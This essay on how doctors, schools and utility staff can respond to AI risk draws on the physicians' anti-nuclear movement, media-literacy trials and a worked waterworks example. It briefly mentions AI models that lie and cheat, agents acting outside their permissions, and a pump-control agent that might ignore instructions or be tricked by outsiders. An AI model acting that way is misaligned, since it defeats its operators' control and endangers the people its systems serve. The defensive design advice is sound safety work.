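A second campaign concerned nuclear war itself. In 1961 the Boston cardiologist Bernard Lown and his colleagues founded Physicians for Social Responsibility, and the next year the *New England Journal of Medicine* published their analysis of an imagined attack on Boston. They estimated about 1,700 injured people for each doctor still able to work. At 15 minutes per patient, a doctor would have to work almost 18 days without sleep to see each of them once.

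These doctors therefore criticised preparations for nuclear war. Governments were planning shelters and emergency hospitals, and *Global Environmental Change*, an article on what clinicians can do about climate change, reports that members of the medical community worried about the "illusion" of being medically prepared. If people believed that hospitals could cope, they might find nuclear war more acceptable. The physicians argued for prevention instead. Any plan for living with a catastrophic technology raises the same question of whether preparation gives false reassurance. Drills would have made little difference in the nuclear attack on Boston that Lown described, but a hospital that practises working without computers reduces the harm from a cyberattack.

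In 1980 Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Chazov treated the Soviet leadership, which gave the group a way to reach people in power. Doctors from both sides presented the same medical findings, so neither government could easily dismiss them as the enemy's claims. In June 1982 Soviet television broadcast an hour of discussion between American and Soviet doctors, and viewers who normally heard only the government's view learned that doctors could do almost nothing for them after a nuclear attack. The movement grew to 135,000 clinicians, according to *Global Environmental Change*, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

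The movement's connection to the Kremlin was also its weakest point. *Geopolitical Issues and Responsibilities of Medical and Scientific Journals* recalls that critics attacked the movement as a vehicle of Soviet propaganda. Chazov had signed a letter in 1973 denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, and Soviet authorities harassed independent peace campaigners at home while approved doctors travelled to congresses abroad. American doctors could criticise their own government in public, but their Soviet colleagues could not, though this did not make the figures about burns and hospital beds wrong.

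### Did the physicians change policy?

People from the movement make large claims about its influence. *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023), an editorial by medical journal editors and others, says that health professionals led by IPPNW "helped to end the Cold War arms race" and that this was recognised with the Nobel Prize. Three of its authors are past presidents of IPPNW. One of them, Tilman Ruff, goes further in InSight+ (2025), crediting health professionals with substantial contributions to ending nuclear testing and the Cold War.

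The physicians won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, too early to have won it for ending the arms race. The number of nuclear weapons in the world peaked at more than 70,000 in 1986, according to AAFP's *Health Professionals Speak Out against the New Nuclear Arms Race*. The two superpowers did not agree to abolish a whole class of missiles until December 1987. The Nobel committee had praised the physicians for spreading authoritative information and making people aware of what nuclear war would do, which was a real achievement but a smaller one than ending an arms race.

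Historians disagree about how much the physicians influenced policy. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces how physicians and scientists with contacts across the Cold War divide influenced Soviet policy, including Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to stop nuclear tests in August 1985. He attributes the timing of their success to the centralised Soviet state, in which outsiders rarely reached the leader but a leader who agreed with them could act quickly. Gorbachev wrote in *Perestroika* (1987) that no serious politician had the right to ignore the physicians' conclusions. In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), Wittner also credits the wider anti-nuclear movement with restraining governments.

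Sceptics give other reasons for the Soviet retreat from the Cold War. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that the main reason was that the Soviet economy could no longer bear the cost of the rivalry. Others credit Ronald Reagan's military build-up. If either explanation is right, Gorbachev would have sought arms control anyway, and the physicians gave him a respectable public reason for it.

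Doctors most plausibly helped a leader who was already willing to listen. There is much less evidence that they could persuade an unwilling one. The United States did not join the Soviet test moratorium, and Soviet testing resumed in 1987. Later, IPPNW launched the campaign behind the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Abbasi and colleagues describe the treaty as a pathway to abolition. By 2023 it had 68 member states, none with nuclear weapons.

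### From nuclear weapons to AI

Some of the same people used this method to warn about AI. *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) appeared in *BMJ Global Health* in May 2023. Two of its five authors held leading posts in IPPNW, Ruth Mitchell as chair of the board and Carlos Umaña as co-president.

They described three threats from the misuse of AI and from society's failure to regulate it. Governments and others could use it to manipulate and watch people, armies could build cheap weapons that choose their own targets, and automation could put many people out of work, which has long been associated with worse health. They considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a then-theoretical machine able to learn the full range of human tasks, a larger danger because it might harm or subjugate people. According to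 Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023), they compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons in the 1980s.

Their best-known demand became broader as it spread. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ* describes a call for a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI. The publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, describes a call to halt AI research in general until governments regulate it. A doctor could support the narrow demand and reject the broad one, which would also stop work on software that reads cancer scans. The press release labels the article as analysis and opinion, so the call was based on argument rather than new medical data. Governments imposed neither moratorium.

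Few doctors followed at first. In *Global health in the age of AI*, Faerron Guzmán (2024) urged the global health community to take part in AI governance, but in May 2025 Armitage (2025) complained in *Artificial general intelligence* that health professionals had still paid almost no attention to AGI. That September, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, Armitage (2025) called for a coalition modelled on International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. It would study and publicise the effects of AI on health, assess AI-assisted biological threats, write guidelines for safe use and press for regulation.

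Some of his examples are easy to imagine, such as an attack that alters patient records. Others are thought experiments, such as a powerful system with the goal of improving maternal health that uses forced sterilisation to prevent pregnancies. Doctors can judge how harmful either event would be, but they would have to ask AI researchers how likely the second is.

A coalition needs members who know about the subject, so Armitage next planned to teach clinicians. His proposal on Manifund has three parts:

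- a survey of what health professionals understand about catastrophic AI risk, with a target of 500 to 1,000 responses
- a free online course of two to four hours, with a test before and after
- a free newsletter

The budget is $50,000 over 18 months, including $31,500 for staff time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave an initial $10,000. The tests can measure whether clinicians learn from the course, but not whether they go on to speak out or whether anyone listens. The survey would go out through professional networks, where people already interested in AI may be more likely to answer, so it could overstate how much the average doctor knows.

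Armitage, Khurana and Jentzen founded Physicians for AI Safety in September 2026. They ask physicians, trainee doctors and medical students in any country to sign a one-sentence statement that preventing severe harm from AI is "a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war". The sentence closely follows the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which AI experts and public figures signed in 2023, but refers to severe harm instead of extinction. Doctors who think extinction far-fetched can therefore sign it. But the broader wording also makes it less clear whether a signatory fears engineered pandemics, wrong prescriptions or something else.

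Armitage and his co-founders say they oppose deploying advanced systems without proven safeguards. They support safety research, independent evaluation, openness about incidents, and effective national and international governance. Like the nuclear physicians, they mostly aim to prevent harm at its source. People who sign the sentence do not endorse these positions by doing so, because the founders left particular policies and forecasts out of it.

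The new group wants to show that many physicians share its concern, but neither its October article nor its recruiting letter gives the number of signatures. *Physicians For AI Safety* (Deaton, 2026) reproduces the letter, which names one signatory, Ira Helfand, a past president of IPPNW. His support connects the group to the nuclear movement but does not show how far the group has spread beyond existing campaigners. IPPNW also drew strength from having founders on both sides of the Cold War. The new group's founders come from the United States, Germany and Britain, and their warning would probably be more persuasive to Chinese developers and officials if Chinese doctors supported it.

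### Expertise, trust and self-interest

Doctors who warn about AI are open to the objection that they are not experts on it. The physicians who warned about nuclear war were not weapons designers either, but they could speak with authority about injuries and hospitals, and nobody in 1962 doubted that nuclear bombs worked. People disagree about whether future AI systems will escape control, and doctors mostly rely on AI researchers to judge this. A thousand doctors' signatures would therefore add little independent evidence about the likelihood of disaster, though they would show that people who might have to treat the casualties find the researchers' case convincing. A warning is more credible if it makes clear which parts rest on medical knowledge.

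Critics also fear that by issuing public warnings, doctors will lose trust that they need for other purposes. Something similar happened to the journal *Nature* after it endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang (2023) told some of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who heard of it trusted the journal much less and were less willing to read its articles on vaccines, and the study found little sign that anyone changed their view of the candidates. But in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans various statements by a fictional climate scientist, and most kinds of advocacy did no measurable damage to the scientist's credibility. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants.

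Together, the experiments suggest that doctors risk less when they warn of a danger than when they take sides in an election or promote a disputed solution. That supports the founders' decision to leave policies out of their sentence. But they can't fully control how others use it. Deaton published the letter on a progressive political blog, presented it as a response to the Trump administration's health secretary and wrongly described the sentence as a joint statement with six large medical societies. Doctors can also tire their audience by issuing too many warnings. More than 200 health journals published a call for emergency action on climate change in 2021, and more than 120 have recently published an editorial on nuclear weapons.

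The six societies had in fact issued a separate text, which defended doctors' judgement in the clinic and was not about catastrophic risk. On September 29, 2026, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit in Washington that AI could offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He added that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, it was now malpractice for doctors to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. Littrell (2026) reports in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* that the American Medical Association (AMA) and five specialty societies replied the next day that such claims diminish physicians' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) is dated October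 1.

Their statement still illustrates the problem of self-interest. That week the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI could already do 16% to 22% of US outpatient care (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash as debate over medical AI*). The AMA had insisted, in a framework published in August, that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The societies may well be right about patient safety, but they are also defending their members' work. People who hear doctors warn about AI in both settings could reasonably suspect that the profession just dislikes a competitor.

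Physicians for AI Safety has a fairly good answer to the charge that doctors are protecting their income. Independent evaluation and incident reporting would not do that, and Armitage and his co-founders state that they do not oppose all forms of AI. Doctors as a group are hardly hostile to AI either. Littrell cites an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians in which 81% used it professionally. AI companies have interests too. Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, helped sponsor the summit at which Kennedy spoke, where an OpenAI manager told the audience that failing to get a second opinion from AI was malpractice.

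The benefits that patients might lose are a stronger objection to doctors' warnings about AI than self-interest is. Nuclear weapons had no medical use, so physicians in the 1980s could demand their abolition without depriving patients of treatment. By contrast, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in September 2026 that AI alone would probably do the cognitive parts of medicine better than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies they relied on were simulations. But if Emanuel and Khosla are even partly right, a broad halt to AI research would delay treatment for patients, so doctors who call for restrictions should specify which systems they mean.

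### Making an invisible danger measurable

The doctors who warned about nuclear war could also point to photographs and survivors from Hiroshima to show what a bomb did to a body. Armitage concedes that the risks of advanced AI are less immediately visceral. The worst of them have not happened, and many present harms resemble ones that happened before AI, such as delusions, fraud and wrong doses.

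Strontium-90 was invisible too, but parents in St Louis became concerned without seeing an injured child, because measurements showed that the amount in their own children's teeth was rising. A campaign on AI could look for a similar measure. Doctors might, for instance, ask the same few questions about chatbot use at every psychiatric admission in a group of hospitals and publish the results each year. Hospitals could count how often an AI agent acted outside its permissions in a clinical system. Doctors would then be reporting something they had measured themselves, though neither figure would show how likely people are to lose control of a far more capable system, and a rise in either might only reflect wider use.

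Armitage wants his proposed coalition to do this kind of work, researching and documenting the effects of AI on health with the rigour that IPPNW applied to atomic weapons. This research would be slower and more expensive than collecting signatures. The Baby Tooth Survey took almost three years to publish its first results, and it depended on parents to post their children's teeth and volunteers to catalogue them.

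## Teaching people to cope with AI: what schools can do and what trials show

A public warning can make people worry about AI without telling them what to do when a caller who sounds like someone they know asks for money. Schools could teach this, and they reach almost every child. Many pupils already use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school.

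"AI education" can mean four different things, and people often cite evidence for one of them in support of another.

| Kind of teaching | Example of a lesson | Harm it could reduce | How it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching with AI | Practising algebra with a chatbot tutor | None directly | It may help or hinder learning in the subject |
| Teaching how AI works | Finding the invented references in a chatbot's answer | Reliance on wrong answers, emotional dependence on a chatbot, loss of private data | Pupils learn that a fluent answer can be false and that the program is not a friend |
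| Media literacy | Tracing a viral video back to whoever first posted it | Fraud, false news, fake recordings | Pupils check before they believe something, pay for it or pass it on |
| Teaching about severe AI risks | Debating who may release a model that could help make a weapon | Biological attacks, major cyberattacks, loss of control | Only indirectly, through pupils' later votes and careers |

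Pupils can learn not to send money to scammers, but they cannot stop an AI system from acting against its operators' intentions. Lessons about severe risks therefore help mainly by building support for preventing those risks at the source. They work slowly, because a 15-year-old in 2026 cannot vote in most countries until 2029.

### A framework and an international test

The AI Literacy Framework for primary and secondary schools is the closest thing to an agreed syllabus. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission released a draft in May 2025, took comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries and launched the final version on June 18, 2026, according to their *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists its four domains as engaging with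 AI, creating with AI, managing AI and shaping AI. For example, a pupil might question a chatbot's answer, write a story with its help, decide which parts of a project to do herself and discuss how her school should use AI.

The framework is a common reference with classroom examples, and no country has to adopt it. It mostly covers how AI works and how to use and judge it. *AILit Framework*, a page on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, lists ethical themes that run through the framework, including fairness, privacy, misinformation and environmental sustainability. The list does not include biological misuse or loss of control.

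A teacher who wants to cover those subjects has little guidance. There seems to be no good trial of teaching schoolchildren about severe AI risks, and the course that Armitage plans is for clinicians. Such lessons could frighten children about dangers they can do nothing to prevent. But older pupils will hear predictions of extinction online anyway, and a teacher can at least help them separate what AI systems have already done from what people forecast.

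The OECD also plans to test pupils' media and AI literacy in 2029, in a new section of its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares the skills of 15-year-olds. Pupils will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. ACER, an Australian educational research organisation, will run the survey in more than 90 countries and economies. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) gives only a first draft of the definition of what the new section will measure.

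The results will show which countries' pupils do well, but not whether lessons are the reason, since rich countries with good schools may do well on any test. Ministries may also design courses around the test before anyone knows which lessons work. Randomised trials provide better evidence of what works, and most of them concern media literacy.

### Believing fewer falsehoods and telling true from false

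Suppose a pupil reads five true headlines and five false ones, and believes four of the true ones and three of the false ones. After a course, she believes only one of the false ones. If she still believes four of the true ones, she has become better at telling true from false. But if she now believes only two of the true ones, she has just become more suspicious, because her belief in both kinds of headline has fallen by 40 percentage points, from 60% to 20% for false ones and from 80% to 40% for true ones.

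A trial that counts only false beliefs would report the same success in both cases. Researchers therefore measure *discernment*, often by subtracting the average accuracy rating for false items from the average for true ones. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, argue that even this difference can fail to separate better judgement from general suspicion. They prefer the area under the curve, a measure from signal detection theory. It is the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. If a pupil lowers all her ratings by one point, her score doesn't change because the headlines stay in the same order.

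The distinction matters because most of the news people see is true. Suppose a pupil sees 100 items, five of them false. If a course leads her to reject two more of the false items but also to doubt one in ten of the true ones, she avoids two false beliefs but doubts nine or ten true items. Realistic AI fakes make general suspicion more tempting, and a politician caught on a genuine recording benefits if voters have learned that any recording might be fake.

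### Tips and games

In one of the most widespread media literacy campaigns, Facebook showed users in 14 countries a list of tips in 2017, including advice to be sceptical of shocking headlines. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested the tips on about 4,900 Americans. A randomly chosen group saw the tips, and everyone rated the accuracy of headlines. People who saw the tips rated 24% of false headlines as accurate, compared with 32% among those who didn't. Belief in mainstream headlines also fell, but only from 57% to 55%.

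Guess and colleagues calculate that discernment improved by 26.5%. But at these rates, if someone sees more than about four mainstream headlines for every false one, most of the extra doubts the tips cause would be about mainstream headlines. About three weeks later, the extra doubt about mainstream news was no longer measurable, and only about a third of the gain in discernment remained. The tips also had no measurable effect on which news sites people visited.

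In India, a shorter list of tips improved discernment by about 17% among highly educated people online, but the effect was no longer detectable at the follow-up. The tips had no effect on people interviewed face to face in a largely rural area of the north. The subject of the news may also matter. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* describes an American trial in which such tips made adults doubt both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

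Other researchers warn people about manipulation before they encounter it. They compare this to vaccination, with a weak dose of misinformation helping people resist stronger ones. More than a million people have played the online game *Bad News*, in which they try to gain followers by spreading falsehoods. Players learn six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, inventing conspiracies and trolling.

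Early trials found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data and found that in all but two cases players had become more suspicious in general and no better at telling true from false. The more impressive exception was a trial with 1,002 people in India. Every participant rated one set of headlines before playing and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier to judge.

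Seabrooke and colleagues checked this with 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order. Neither discernment nor suspicion changed, though the sample was too small to rule out a very slight benefit. In a Swedish study of 516 pupils aged 16 to 19, discernment improved by a statistically significant but tiny 0.06 standard deviations, and the study had no control group.

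Short warning videos have done a little better, though on a different measure. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran them as YouTube advertisements, and viewers became about 5% better at recognising manipulation techniques. But an honest vaccination campaign may also use emotional language, so someone who recognises the technique still has to check whether the message is true.

### A longer course in Bihar

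In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested an approach closer to ordinary schooling. They worked with a government agency in Bihar, India's poorest state, and recruited 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages. In about half of the villages, chosen at random, pupils took four 90-minute classes on misinformation over 14 weeks. The classes covered pupils' own biases, how to judge a source and what to say to a relative who repeats a false claim. Pupils in the other villages took classes in conversational English, so the two groups differed mainly in what they learned.

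In the weeks after the last class, the first group was 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true health stories from false ones. Amar and colleagues estimate that the course moved a typical pupil from the middle of the group to the 61st percentile. Only two of the eight stories had come up in class, so pupils were not just remembering answers. Their belief in true stories fell slightly at first, but this effect was gone four months later, when the researchers telephoned a random sample of 2,059 pupils.

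At that point the gain on health stories was still 0.26 standard deviations. Pupils who had taken the course also scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on political stories, although the teachers had avoided politics and the stories had spread during an election after the classes ended. The researchers also questioned one parent or guardian of each pupil. Those whose children had taken the course were 0.27 standard deviations better at judging health stories, perhaps because pupils brought home printed summaries and had to discuss some of their homework with the family.

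The course changed pupils' judgement more than their actions. Pupils said they would pass on less misinformation, but they remained reluctant to correct a friend. Boys became more willing to take part in efforts against misinformation, but girls did not, which the researchers attribute to norms that discourage girls from confronting people or acting in public. All these results come from surveys, and nobody observed what pupils did with a real rumour.

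The course succeeded where short lists of tips had failed in rural India, so repetition and discussion probably matter. But the trial cannot separate their effects from those of the course's other advantages. The organisers picked 50 teachers from 400 applicants, trained them and held classes in well-equipped libraries after school. They recruited the English teachers separately, so better teachers may explain some of the difference. A planned study in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy, according to Schoenberger.

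Pupils in Bihar also had more room to improve than pupils in many other places. In the comparison group, 55% believed that exorcism could cure snake bites. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which combines studies of 194,438 people in 40 countries, concludes that most people can already distinguish true news from fact-checked false news when asked to. If so, teenagers in rich countries may need a reason to stop and check the news more than they need another lesson in how to check it.

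### Can lessons keep up with AI?

Only 19% of the Bihar pupils used the internet, and the course had little to do with AI. Newer evidence on AI-made material is less encouraging. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. People were correct about 56% of the time, not reliably better than guessing.

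Training can help a little. In a 2025 experiment led by Katie Gray at the University of Reading, people of ordinary ability recognised only 31% of AI-generated faces as fake. Another group recognised 51% after five minutes of training on common flaws, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. Future software may not make those mistakes, and the training could then do harm by leading people to trust a fake face because its teeth look normal. Fake voices are no easier to detect. Sarah Barrington and colleagues found in 2025 that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

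Schools have good reason to teach pupils to check where something came from instead of looking for flaws in it. In January 2024, a fake recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland seemed to make racist remarks. He received threats, and police later arrested the school's athletics director for making the recording. People needed to ask who had recorded the clip and whether anyone else had heard the conversation, because listening more carefully would probably not have helped.

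Professional fact-checkers judge a web page by leaving it to see what other sources say about it, a habit called lateral reading. In a study published in 2022, Sam Wineburg and colleagues taught it in six lessons to high school students in an American city, and the students became better at judging websites than those in ordinary classes. Habits like this should go out of date more slowly than lists of visual clues, because they don't depend on how good the fake is. The equivalent for phone fraud is to hang up on a caller who claims to be a relative and call the relative back on a known number.

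Checking the origin helps less against persuasion, because a chatbot can disclose that it is one and still change someone's mind. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Telling readers that AI had written the text did not make it less persuasive. Pupils would have to check the claims and ask who set up the chatbot and why. Whether lessons can teach them to do this during a friendly conversation is still largely untested.

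### Learning with AI

Much more research exists on teaching with AI, but little of it is strong. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review published in November, draws on a collection of 1,686 papers. Only 52 studies met its standard for testing cause and effect. Most of the new ones took place in universities, and just five of the new studies of student use were in American schools.

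Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it does the work for them. Neither use helps consistently. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on a later test without AI. No study yet shows whether such gains last for months or years. Giving teachers an AI tool can also reduce students' motivation, as happened in Türkiye even though nobody had told the students about the tool.

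Summaries of this research also warrant caution. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 reported benefits, but the auditors found serious flaws in them that peer review had missed.

The review offers almost no evidence about preparedness, since a student who learns chemistry well from a chatbot may still fall for a cloned voice. But its results are relevant to a slower danger, that people who rely on AI to think for them may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong.

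### The pauses in New York and Los Angeles

In early September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children up to eighth grade (about age 14), according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Up to 50,000 high school students may take part in five closely supervised pilots. The city also bans companion chatbots, designed to act as a friend or partner, in every grade. Exceptions cover students with disabilities and those learning English, among others.

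Los Angeles went further and blocked the tools for all of its estimated 378,000 students. The block applies only on the district's laptops and tablets or when a student logs in with a district account. Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that the announcement surprised school board members. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use AI under supervision after completing a lesson on digital citizenship. The idea may spread, as candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

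The case for a pause is stronger for young children than for teenagers. Children who are still learning to write need to do the difficult parts themselves, and the Stanford review gives some support to the fear that AI lets students skip them. Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reports that the effects can differ with a child's age and the skill in question. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing benefits in elementary or middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies. He is mostly right, but Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which American middle school students with an AI tutor did better on the material they had practised, though only if they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

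Mayor Mamdani compares AI to a stove, which a 16-year-old is old enough to use but a six-year-old is not (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). His critics could use the same comparison, because children learn to cook safely by standing next to an adult who is cooking. Students who never use AI at school may learn about it alone on their phones, and neither city can prevent that. Blocking AI completely is technically very difficult even on school computers, because companies are building it into so many ordinary programs (Klein, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, 2026).

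A classroom ban alone does little to prepare children for harm from AI, because fraudsters and companion chatbots mostly reach them outside school. Jo Anne Simon, a member of the state assembly, defended the New York policy by pointing to evidence that AI models lie and cheat, but keeping a model out of a classroom does not change how it behaves anywhere else.

Even where AI use is banned, teachers can still teach about it. A teacher can print out a chatbot's answer and ask a class of 12-year-olds to find the mistakes. New York requires every high school student to take two 45-minute modules on how AI works, privacy, bias and proper use at school, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. That is 90 minutes in total, compared with six hours in Bihar. Pupils in Bihar seemed to need at least two of their 90-minute classes before anything changed, but this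 evidence is weak because keener pupils may have attended more often.

A New York coalition that includes teachers, parents and students will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. It may not learn much from the pilots, because schools apply to join and those that do may already differ from the rest. If more schools apply than the city can accept, the city could choose among them by lottery and compare the schools it accepted with those it turned away.

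### Fabricated sexual images of pupils

Some apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, and students have used them on classmates. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, 15% of high school students knew of a fabricated sexual image of someone connected with their school.

Learning to detect fakes does not help the victim, because a picture can humiliate her and follow her for years even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. But lessons might change whether pupils make such pictures and pass them on. The Bihar results suggest that it is easier to teach pupils not to share something than to teach them to confront the friend who sent it. Asking them to stop forwarding the picture and tell an adult is therefore probably more realistic than asking them to challenge the boy who made it. There is little good evidence so far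 that any lesson reduces the number of these images.

Suppose a 14-year-old tells her teacher that boys are passing round such a picture in a group chat. The teacher can take her seriously, write down what she says and tell the person responsible for child protection the same day. The teacher should not ask to see the picture or have anyone forward it, because that spreads it further and may be a crime even when the motive is to help. The teacher can also tell the family about Take It Down, a free service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It creates a digital fingerprint of the image on the user's device, which participating platforms can use to find copies, so the family doesn't have to send the picture to anyone. But the service needs a copy of the image, and the victim of a fake may never have had one.

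The school has to handle the rest of the immediate response. If its rules cover only real photographs, the boys may argue that they broke none. Under clear rules, a fabricated image counts as sexual harassment, designated staff call the parents and the police, and the girl isn't the one who has to change classes. A school that writes these rules in advance can act within hours.

Teachers and schools cannot make a website delete the picture. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which is separate from the service of the same name, makes it a crime to publish such images. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal comes after the harm has begun, however, and does not reach copies that pupils have saved on their phones. Preventing such pictures from being made would require app stores to remove the apps and developers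 to build image models that do not produce them. Teachers can press for these changes only as citizens or through their unions.

### Teachers' time and companies' money

All of this is demanding for teachers. RAND found that 48% of American school districts had trained teachers on AI by the autumn of 2024, up from 23% a year earlier, but a single session on lesson planning could count as training. Teachers are also short of time. Amar and colleagues hired outside teachers partly because Bihar's own were overburdened and often absent. They put the full cost at $4.84 per pupil and estimate that it would fall below $1 with existing teachers and without one-off costs such as writing the curriculum. The trial did not test this cheaper version, which most governments would choose.

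Technology companies have offered to fill the gap. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a $23 million academy, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to train 400,000 teachers over five years. CodeAI, the non-profit formerly called Code.org that supported the OECD and Commission framework, has also long relied on donations from large technology companies. One of New York's five pilots is a programme from the chip maker Intel, although the city's mayor distrusts research that companies pay for.

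A course funded by an AI company can still be accurate, and engineers who build AI systems know things about them that few teachers do. The bias is more likely to show in what the course leaves out. A company that sells chatbots to schools has more reason to teach pupils how to write better prompts than to teach them when to stop using one, or to discuss whether it should have released its latest model. Schools can reduce the problem by insisting that companies have no say over the content and by asking outsiders to test what pupils learn. Public funding would remove the conflict of interest. The Bihar course suggests that this need not be expensive, although six hours of a teacher's time would cost much more in America than in India.

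## Keeping essential systems working: engineers, software maintainers and hospital staff

The staff of a waterworks can protect everyone who drinks its water, including people who have never heard of AI agents. Their work takes two forms. *Hardening* means making a system harder to break, for example by correcting a flaw in its software or taking a pump controller off the internet. *Continuity* means keeping a service going after the system breaks, for example by running the pumps by hand. In Bernardi's scheme, hardening is mostly defence and continuity is mostly remedy.

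Hardening and continuity help whatever causes the disruption. A valve that someone can turn by hand is as useful after a storm or a botched update as after an attack by an AI agent, so the work is worthwhile even if the worst forecasts about AI turn out to be wrong. Hardening and continuity don't make AI models themselves safer. That kind of prevention at the source is a job for the staff of frontier developers.

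### Six steps at a small waterworks

Suppose a town of 8,000 people gets its water from two wells, a treatment building and a tank on a hill. Five people work on the system, none of them a security specialist. Last year they bought an AI agent that decides when to run the pumps based on the tank level, the weather forecast and the price of electricity. Real towns commonly have the same weaknesses.

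The chief operator begins by listing where the utility uses AI. Besides the pump agent, she finds a chatbot that answers billing questions, an assistant added by an office software update, and a tool an outside contractor uses to write code for the controllers. For each one, she notes what it can read, what it can change and how to switch it off. She lists the ordinary software too, because she can't repair a program she doesn't know she has. The US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to make this kind of inventory when serious flaws came to light in the web programming language PHP in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026).

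Next she limits what the agent can access. It needs the tank level and the pump switches, but not the chlorine dosing system or the customer records. Telling it not to change the chlorine is a weak safeguard, since it may ignore the instruction or an outsider may trick it. It is safer to give the agent an account without permission to change the dose, and safer still to install a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount, because no software can override that limit. The drawback is some lost efficiency, since the agent can't adjust the dose to save chlorine.

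Her third step is to keep a manual fallback. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US agencies said the attackers had probably exploited devices that were open to the internet and still had their factory password, 1111. Staff switched to manual operation and customers kept their water. In the invented town, manual operation means someone drives up the hill, reads a gauge and phones a colleague, who starts a pump. Five people could do that for a week but probably not for two months. If the utility cuts a post because the agent now does the work, it also loses someone who could help run the system by hand.

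To find problems before an attack, the crew rehearses on a mild day with low demand. They switch off the AI agent for a full shift and run everything by hand. They may discover that the only copy of the emergency phone list is on the server, or that the one person who knew how to override the second pump has retired.

The fifth step is patching, which means installing a supplier's fix for a flaw. The operator starts with machines that can be reached from the internet, because anyone online can try to attack them. She tests each patch on a spare controller, keeps the old version in case she needs to restore it, and updates one well at a time while her colleagues are on site.

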